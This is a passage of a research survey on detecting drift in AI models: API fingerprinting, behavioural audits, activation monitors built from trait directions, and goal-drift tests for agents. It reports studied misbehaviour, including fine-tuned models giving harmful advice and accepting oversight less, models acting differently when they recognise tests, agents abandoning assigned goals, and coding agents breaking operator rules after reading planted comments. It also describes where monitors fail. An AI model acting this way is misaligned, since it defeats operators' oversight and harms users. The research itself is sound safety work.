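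A model gives each possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by δ, the probability of the higher-scoring token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

If a small update to a model raises one token's score by 0.01, the effect on its outputs depends on the temperature and on whether that token was tied with another beforehand.

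| Temperature | Tied tokens (50% before the update) | Favourite with a lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 88.1% before, 88.2% after |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | almost 100% before and after |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | almost 100% before and after |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | almost 100% before and after |

Dividing by a small T magnifies the difference between the scores. For a small update of size δ, the probability moves by about (δ/T) · p(1 − p), while the random variation of a single reply has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)]. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

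(δ/T) · √[p(1 − p)].

At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature, so the ratio is δ/(2T) and grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T grows, so the ratio falls to zero. A low temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive to a change, but leaves ordinary prompts nearly useless for detecting one.

Exact ties between scores are common, even though scores that can take any value should almost never tie. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to small variations in the server's arithmetic. To find ties, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later checks collect three replies to each.

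Suppose the model begins its reply to a prompt with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" half the time. If nothing has changed, the chance that ten later replies all begin with the same word is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%.

If an update has broken the tie, one would expect ten identical words. But a prompt with an unchanged 90–10 split also produces ten identical words about 35% of the time, so the baseline matters. Three replies to a fair tie agree 25% of the time, so three matching replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would each give three matching replies by chance only about 0.1% of the time, provided that the prompts vary independently.

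The table below compares the three methods. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | Border-input tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must see | Text | Token probabilities | The first token |
| AUC on small changes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cost per year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Share of endpoints usable | Any that return text | 23% of 710 | 73–78% of 131 |
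| Endpoints flagged in practice | 11 of 31, against published weights | 29 of 189 in over four months | 8 of 53 in 23 days |

The AUC for border inputs comes from an extended benchmark with nine models and some smaller changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. On that benchmark, a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached an AUC of 0.88 but cost $67 a year. Mostly the same team developed log-probability tracking, border-input tracking and the benchmark.

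The share of usable endpoints may not be the same for more expensive models, because the 131 endpoints were all inexpensive. The search for ties must also be repeated for each model. Two endpoints failed because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

### What an alarm leaves open

All three tests react to any systematic difference in output, whether it comes from new weights, a different graphics card, a software update or a new system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does not try to separate these causes, since any of them can affect reproducibility. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs identical conditions, but the travel company wants to know whether its agent still asks before it pays, and new hardware at the provider could also set off the alarm.

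A detected change can be trivial. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens returned by a provider called Chutes changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. The size of the statistic is also only a rough guide to a change's importance. When Gao and colleagues compared hosts on programming problems, the distance between their outputs accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

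These tests can also miss a change. A provider could shorten answers by adjusting when the model stops, without changing the first token. And because the tests usually query the rented model directly, they would miss a customer memory that the travel company had switched on.

Providers seldom help to interpret an alarm. Of the companies that the log-probability researchers contacted in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Public changelogs can be more useful. One of the eight alarms from border inputs matched an entry in which Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model. Two other alarms may reflect a similar substitution, and the remaining five have no public explanation. Log-probability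 tracking and border-input tracking cost a few dollars a year or less and are most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test.

### Testing one chosen behaviour

A company that cares about one behaviour can test it directly and ignore other differences. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give the old and new models the same stream of prompts. A function scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity or translation quality, and a betting-based test compares the two models' scores.

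The bettor starts with one unit of wealth. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network trained only on earlier batches chooses a function φ that should separate the old scores from the new ones. For each prompt, with b as the old model's score and b′ as the new model's, the test multiplies the wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

Here, ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the true change is within ε, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20, so its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the auditor looks. This solves the problem of repeated looks from the previous section. The test also ends quickly when the change is large. If the bets gain 1% per prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

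Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training. The test detected almost 80% of even the mildest cases within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

In the translation experiment, the tolerance ε was the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's scores. The test then flagged a switch from Llama 3 to a stronger translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples. Setting ε this way lets an auditor ask whether an update changes scores more than a familiar change of prompt does.

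A behaviour can shift even when the developer is working on something else. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on ordinary language tasks raised its toxicity. The largest rise came from a mixture of tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and was greater than the rise in a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

The drawback of this focus is that the auditor must choose the behaviour in advance and have a reliable way to score it. Richter and colleagues note that reliable scoring is still an open problem for deception. Their test can also miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts would rarely contain that trigger. Since both models answer the same prompts, the travel company would need either continued access to the March model or a large store of its answers.

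### Comparing a group of agents

An operator with many agents can use the group as a frame of reference. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). They ask every agent the same questions several times on each date and convert the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. After averaging each agent's embeddings for each question on each date, they calculate the distance between every pair of agents across all dates. They then assign each agent a point for each date so that the distances between points match the calculated ones as closely as possible.

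An agent's drift is the distance between its points on the map on two dates. To estimate how far an unchanged agent would seem to move, the test shuffles the agent's answers between the dates and places it on the same map again. In simulations, adding agents made the map more stable and the test more likely to detect a real change.

The main experiment used 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All ran on the same small model, which answered each question using the politician's two most relevant tweets up to the date being tested. The model stayed the same while the tweets changed between 2018 and 2024, so the experiment captures drift that a test of the model alone would miss.

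The researchers asked about public health, general politics and candy, with the last two as controls. Changes in the answers about public health clustered around the Covid-19 pandemic (p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker for politics (p = 0.11) and absent for candy (p = 0.956). The controls make it unlikely that a general change in how politicians tweet explains the result.

A flag on a single agent is less convincing. In simulations, the test flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5%. Bridgeford and Helm accepted this because correcting it with more answers would have taken four times as much computation. A variant of the test restores the 5% rate but loses some power. The test also flagged changes in the real agents on every topic, including candy. The map shows how far an agent has moved but not which opinions changed.

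### A result that GPT-4o reversed

A case from June 2026 shows how easily an observed change becomes a claim about its cause. In Liu's *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an agent chose among 11 styles of prompt, such as "solve step by step". GPT-4o judged the resulting answers in pairs, and the agent gave more weight to the styles that won. Liu measured what the paper calls coupling, which is how much earlier practice on one kind of task altered the agent's final weights on another:

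γ = ‖w(with earlier practice) − w(without)‖ / ‖w(without)‖.

In May, eight runs gave average couplings of 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other. In June, eight runs with the same protocol all gave zero. Both batches requested the same dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, through an intermediary called api2d. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

The two batches differ, but the update is only inferred, and the zeros are a reason to doubt it. The agent picks styles at random and adjusts its weights after each verdict, so even a judge with new preferences should leave small differences between runs. Zero in every run would be expected if the weights had never changed, perhaps because the requests failed or the software could not read the replies. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu excludes another GPT-4o result of zero as a data artifact.

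The intermediary is another possible cause. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where their access comes from. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each reseller. The paper masks the resellers' names, so it is not evidence about api2d in particular, but it makes substitution by an intermediary a realistic explanation.

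The coupling returned on 27 June, when Liu ran the experiment through a different service, DMXAPI, with two versions of the rule for adjusting weights. Across five runs of each version, the averages ranged from 0.95 to 1.25, and no run gave zero. If OpenAI had changed the model by the time of the earlier June batch, the coupling should still have been absent on 27 June, unless OpenAI had reversed the change or the two services were supplying different models. A fault or substitution limited to the earlier batch explains the results more simply.

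Liu lists a DMXAPI run as a completed replication on the official API, but says in the paper's limitations section that no such replication was attempted. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found no change in this version of GPT-4o at OpenAI between June and December 2025, but that period ended months before Liu's experiment, so the finding does not rule out a later change.

The silent update therefore remains a hypothesis. The raw replies from the June batch would show whether the judge returned readable verdicts. If it did, sending the same comparisons through api2d and directly to OpenAI on the same day would show whether the two routes still behave differently.

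## Detecting a change in dispositions, from answers and from activations

Richter and colleagues' test follows one behaviour, such as toxicity, that a scoring function can measure in almost any answer. Other tendencies appear only in certain situations, such as whether the booking agent accepts an instruction to stop halfway through a purchase, or whether it asks for more access to a customer's card than the trip requires. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a stable tendency of this kind a disposition.

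Dispositions, like toxicity, can shift as a side effect of unrelated training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and some of these answers told users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Most of the evidence in this section comes from models in which researchers deliberately produced it.

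An investigator can look for such a shift by scoring the agent's answers to fixed test questions, which requires only black-box access. With white-box access, the investigator can also measure how far the model's activations have moved along a direction associated with the trait.

### Scoring answers, one disposition at a time

Researchers usually score answers by comparing the share that an LLM judge labels as aligned, meaning answers a well-behaved model should give. Many studies of emergent misalignment use just eight open-ended questions and report a single rate.

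Domingues and colleagues examined what that rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and scored each on the eight questions. They also scored each on 3,202 test items covering eight separate behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

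Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. For example, a rise in deception from 50% to 60% of answers gives a shift of 0.2.

The single rate predicted the average shift well, with a correlation of 0.84, but predicted poorly which behaviours had shifted. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, against 0.07 when the researchers compared a model with itself on resampled items. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so chance in training may explain some of these differences.

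Kaplan ran into the same problem in a preliminary test of seven dispositions. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval for the change from −8.2 to +2.4. Yet the score for one disposition fell by about 18 points and another by about 16, though the second result was borderline. Averaging tends to hide such changes, because if seven dispositions carry equal weight, a 14-point fall in one lowers the average by only 2 points.

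### Measuring movement along a trait direction

The second method begins with examples of the trait. It works as follows:

1. Instruct the model to show the trait, give it a range of questions, and record its activations at one layer (one stage of its computation).
2. Repeat this with instructions to show the opposite.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one. This is the trait direction.
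4. Give the March and June models the same neutral prompts, average each model's activations, and measure how far the average has moved along the direction.

If h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activations with and without the trait, the direction d and the movement Δs are

d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

Δs = (h̄_June − h̄_March) · d.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the averages are (5, 1) with the trait and (2, −3) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). If the average on neutral prompts moves from (2, 1) in March to (4, 2) in June, the change is (2, 1), and the movement along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Activation sizes vary greatly between models, so researchers usually divide this number by the typical length of the original model's activations.

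Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this procedure in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes one application, a vector for altruism in a model with 7 billion parameters. A judge rated each response for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if the one written under altruistic instructions scored at least 50 and its opposite scored below 50. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response.

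A direction can separate two sets of examples without measuring the trait it is named after. One check is whether it predicts the effects of fine-tuning. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' vectors predicted, and could control, the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. In another check, *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that called for a trait at five strengths and found that readings along the trait's direction rose roughly in line with the strength requested.

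A stronger check is to alter the activations, which researchers call steering, and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against a trait while the model wrote its answers reduced the trait to below 6% of responses. The text stayed coherent except when steering against hallucination in a Llama model. However, the same experiments suggest that persona vectors are partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse requests, so movement along a vector for sycophancy might partly reflect a change in refusals.

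Even a direction that separates its examples perfectly can be hard to interpret. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight such directions to compare two sets of training text that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets consistently on every fact, and the researchers considered sycophancy the hardest trait to read as a clear sign of misalignment. Directions can also be hard to obtain, because the standard procedure fails if a model refuses to produce examples of the trait. In one such case, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) borrowed the direction from a related fine-tuned model.

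### A monitor built from seven directions

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embodied it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. They then ran 115 neutral prompts through versions of each model saved during fine-tuning, and measured how far each version had moved along each of the seven directions.

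They trained a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven movements. GPT-4o scored each version's answers to provide the correct values, and the researchers labelled a version dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They used four fine-tuning datasets to build the monitor and three others to test it, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 saved versions, of which 217 were dangerous.

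| What the monitor used | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the activations, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor's accuracy depended on both the choice of traits and the method of prediction. When the researchers replaced the seven directions with seven for style, such as formality and humour, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous versions. The figures for the original seven directions come from a random forest, which can combine them in complicated ways. With a simple linear method and the same seven directions, the monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous versions and flagged 21.1% of safe ones, which is no clear improvement on the single persona vector.

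The monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% line in four of 24 dangerous fine-tuning runs, at the same saved version in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than a full test of the answers, so it can show when that test is worth running.

To test whether the monitor reacted to fine-tuning of any kind, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, harmless training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as dangerous training did. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of the harmless versions and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. The size of the movement alone could not have separated them so well, so much of the information was in the pattern across the seven directions.

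These results do not carry over reliably to other settings. The random forest missed every dangerous version of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters when it was applied without adjustment. Refitting it to data from that model cut the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also missed about 22% of dangerous versions when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it failed on models that were misaligned before training began.

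The trait direction can also go out of date when the model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that activation monitors usually still worked after quantization but often failed after fine-tuning. The activations usually still contained the information about the trait, but in a different direction. AUC may not reveal the problem, because it measures only how well a probe ranks examples. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), harmless updates changed how often a probe raised false alarms while barely changing its AUC. Rerunning the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts and counting the alarms was a more effective check.

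### Kaplan's experiment with known doses

Kaplan set out to do for answers what a laboratory does for a scale, which is to check it against itself, check it against known weights and state its precision. The study covers three dispositions:

- Self-interest: whether the model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs.
- Oversight acceptance: whether it accepts being stopped or modified without claiming a right to refuse.
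- Harmful requests: whether it refuses clearly harmful requests, using 35 questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

The first two have 30 questions, each in six wordings. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorts each answer into a category such as "seeks the extra resource", "declines it" or "hedges", and only the clearly aligned category counts as aligned. Kaplan calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings.

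As test cases, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Each result is a comparison with a model trained on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the general effects of fine-tuning. Those general effects were sometimes substantial. Training on correct answers alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

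For the null test, each of 40 configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Rescoring 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and the classifier accounted for only 2 to 16% of the noise. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better classifier would.

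Precision depended on the model and its settings. The table shows the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for three typical comparisons.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

Reasoning here is the text Qwen writes to work through a question before answering, and an operator can switch it off. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and the test could detect small drops. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in the other two cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

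### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The table below shows the main result, which concerns self-interest. The first three rows give the change in the aligned rate, in percentage points. The last row gives how far Qwen's activations moved along the power-seeking direction, as a share of how far they moved at 100% harmful data. This movement was measured with Nghiem and colleagues' published code.

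| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful data was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave an aligned answer 30.4 points less often. This drop was 71% of the drop at 100% harmful data, the same proportion as in the activations. The 75% model also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

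A ceiling effect explains part of this. With reasoning on, the model trained on correct advice gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time, so differences near the top of the scale look small. With reasoning off, the harmful data lowered the aligned rate from 87.8% to 57.4%, which cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of about 5.3. By a rough calculation, the same cut in the odds would lower a rate of 96.6% to 84%, a fall of about 12 points. Kaplan measured a change of −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), so the ceiling does not fully explain the small difference.

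Very little reasoning was needed to produce the effect. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful data, self-interest fell by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, though most of that reasoning was unfinished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence, self-interest fell by about 15 points, compared with 23 points without filler in the same run. The benefit of filler is uncertain because the interval for the difference excluded zero in only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning.

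At 75% harmful data, Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies, so the model did not seem to be planning misaligned answers and then hiding them. This check is fairly coarse because its classifier was tested on answers, not on reasoning. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help separate these explanations, but Kaplan did not try it.

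The result also depended on how long reasoning was handled. In the main experiment, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When a later experiment cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% model showed a small but detectable fall of 4.4 points. A report of "no drift with reasoning on" therefore needs to state how long the model could reason and what happened to unfinished replies.

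### Which reading should count as drift

At 75% harmful data, Qwen's answers in its usual setting suggest that nothing has changed, while its activations suggest a large change. There are good reasons to prefer the answers, since customers receive them and activations also react to harmless changes. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, yet the model trained on correct advice was no less aligned on self-interest. Kaplan could identify the part of the shift caused by harmful content only by comparing two models trained on matched data, and nobody outside the provider will have such a pair for an ordinary update.

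Other work also found that a large movement need not be harmful. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models moved from their default character while playing different roles. This distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Nghiem and colleagues also trained their monitor to match scores from answers, so its accuracy measures how well activations predict answers.

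The argument for counting the activations is that answers show only what the model does under the settings tested, and operators change those settings. They shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and Anthropic's lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code was one such change. A company that tested the 75% model with reasoning on would have approved it, and the altered disposition would have appeared once someone switched reasoning off. By checking the activations, the company would have seen signs of the change before approving the model.

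The definition of drift used here favours judging it from answers rather than activations, provided that each result states its configuration. The 75% model drifted with reasoning off, but its self-interest showed no detectable drift in the main test with reasoning on. A shift in the activations is evidence that the model changed internally and a good reason to test more settings. Answers and activations agreed when reasoning was off, so a customer without white-box access can learn much of what the activations would show by testing with reasoning both on and off.

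Activation readings also need error bars from repeated training runs. Resampling the neutral prompts changed Kaplan's readings by 1 to 3%, but retraining the same model from a different random starting point changed some of them by about 20% of the full shift. Error bars based only on the prompts would therefore be far too narrow.

### How far the results extend

All these experiments changed models on purpose. The studies by Kaplan and by Nghiem and colleagues used small open models and data chosen to cause harm, and neither tested a provider's own update. Evidence on larger models is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and more severe effects in larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It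 is unknown whether reasoning would remove a shift from a much larger model's answers as completely as it did from Qwen's.

The protocol also reflects the choices of one author, Kaplan, who decided which answers count as aligned. The check of the classifier used only 60 replies. An AI assistant labelled all of them, and Kaplan labelled 20. Most doses had a single training run. The reasoning-on results also compare models measured on different servers, and scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. That variation does not cast doubt on the 30-point fall with reasoning off, but it limits what can be concluded from the study about small changes. On a second topic, risky financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points and Qwen's, with reasoning on, by 6. Qwen's fall disappeared once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

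The questions were all in chat format, which is a particular problem for agents. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests while it still misbehaved in agent tasks. To test the booking agent, the company would need to tell it to stop during a purchase and see whether it complies.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better for that reason. Two judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Drift was no lower on the more test-like questions, and Qwen showed no drift in the condition where it mentioned testing most often (75% of questions). A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which compliance differed by more than 1% between conditions in only five.

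A model could still deliberately hide a change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Nghiem and colleagues used activations partly to reduce this problem, but they did not test their monitor on models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Questions drawn unpredictably from real customer requests would be harder to recognise as a test.

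Both methods can also miss a trait that nobody thought to measure, so an investigator may need the open-ended comparisons described later. Simple counts can reveal some unexpected changes. Kaplan recorded how each reply ended and found that the unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering, but after training on correct medical advice it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. None of the three disposition scores would have shown this change.

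## Detecting drift during a long run

The tests described so far compare two configurations, usually with short prompts at the start of a session. During a run, the weights and instructions usually stay the same, but the context (the text the model can read at one time) fills up with messages, tool results and the agent's own replies. When the context is nearly full, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, can drop details.

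A customer planning a month of travel might send the booking agent hundreds of messages, and the agent might ask the customer to confirm each of the first ten payments but make the fortieth without asking. To establish that this is drift, the company has to show that the agent would have asked before making the same payment in a fresh session.

### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective in its instructions as a run goes on. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured it by giving agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposing them to competing objectives. The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional firm and can buy and sell stocks at each step, which represents three months. Its goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks that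 suit this goal are not the ones that maximise profit, so the agent has to choose between the goal and profit.

In one setting, the agent spends 30 steps reading news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which contain a direct instruction to change its goal. In another, the system prompt instructs it to pursue profit first, as a means to its emissions goal, and to switch back when the firm's assets reach a target. The agent has to detect when that happens, and the researchers score the next ten steps.

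They score two kinds of departure, each against a baseline run without pressure or earlier holdings. An agent drifts through action if it buys the wrong stocks or holds back money it should invest. If φ is the share of the available budget that goes into stocks that suit the goal, then

drift through action = φ(baseline run) − φ(test run).

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. An agent drifts through inaction if it fails to sell the stocks it bought while pursuing profit. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, then

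drift through inaction = ψ(test run) − ψ(baseline run).

Suppose an agent starts buying only low-emission stocks but never sells the stocks it already held. It scores zero on the first measure and high on the second, so a test that measured only purchases would miss the problem.

Both scores count a negative result as zero, so random variation alone can produce a positive average. If φ is equally likely to come out 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower than the baseline, the average score is 0.05 even though nothing has changed. A null test would show the size of this effect.

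Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. When the system prompt only stated the goal, the pressure messages produced action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced drift in this setting, but was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed only slight drift through inaction after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Across models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action.

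The researchers also tested why longer runs produced more drift. Replacing the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length removed most of the drift, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of their own earlier turns. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

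### Newer models resist pressure but can inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, all five showed zero drift over 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Menon and colleagues used a more explicit prompt and a different formula. If A is the amount invested in suitable stocks, M the amount in unsuitable ones and B the total budget, then

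drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B.

A fully suitable portfolio scores 0, a fully unsuitable one scores 1, and uninvested cash scores 0.5. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself returns to a score of 0. Under the original formula, its earlier purchases would still count against it.

The newer models performed worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test that included a change of goal. A model can pass every test in a fresh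 session and still continue its predecessor's drift if an operator switches models partway through a task.

The size of this effect depends on the instructions and the task. GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the firm already held, so some of the measured drift may have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency-room queue, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

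Correcting the instructions during a run may not help either. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

Pressure can also come from the material an agent works on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming requests, and placed arguments against the rule in the code's comments. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini's rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and the comments gave reasons to check again. Deliberate violations rose from 0% of runs at the first request to 100% by the ninth. Little drift occurred in the opposite direction, away from security. The violations made the code safer, but they also show that someone who can edit the comments may be able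 to override an operator's instructions.

Saebo and colleagues scored violations with a pattern search, which found every piece of code that broke the rule, and an LLM judge, which looked for signs that the agent had broken it on purpose. In one experiment without opposing comments, the search found more violations as the run went on, but the judge did not find them deliberate. The agents may simply have become worse at following the rule. A company would want to detect both deliberate violations and a decline in rule-following, but the two need different explanations.

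### Longer tasks and legitimate changes of plan

These simulations are short by current standards. The trading runs reached just over 100,000 tokens, while *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports an average of 9.8 million tokens per run across 17 models. The two counts may not be fully comparable, since a total can count the same text again each time the model rereads it. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models.

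*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents on longer, more realistic work and found that none drifted from the task. The agents built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, with several compactions. One model, gpt-6.1-sol, followed its original plan less closely towards the end of large tasks, with adherence falling from 100% to 91.4%. But all its work served the goal, and most of the departures were additions approved after it had written the plan. A monitor that compared the agent's work with its original plan would have raised a false alarm.

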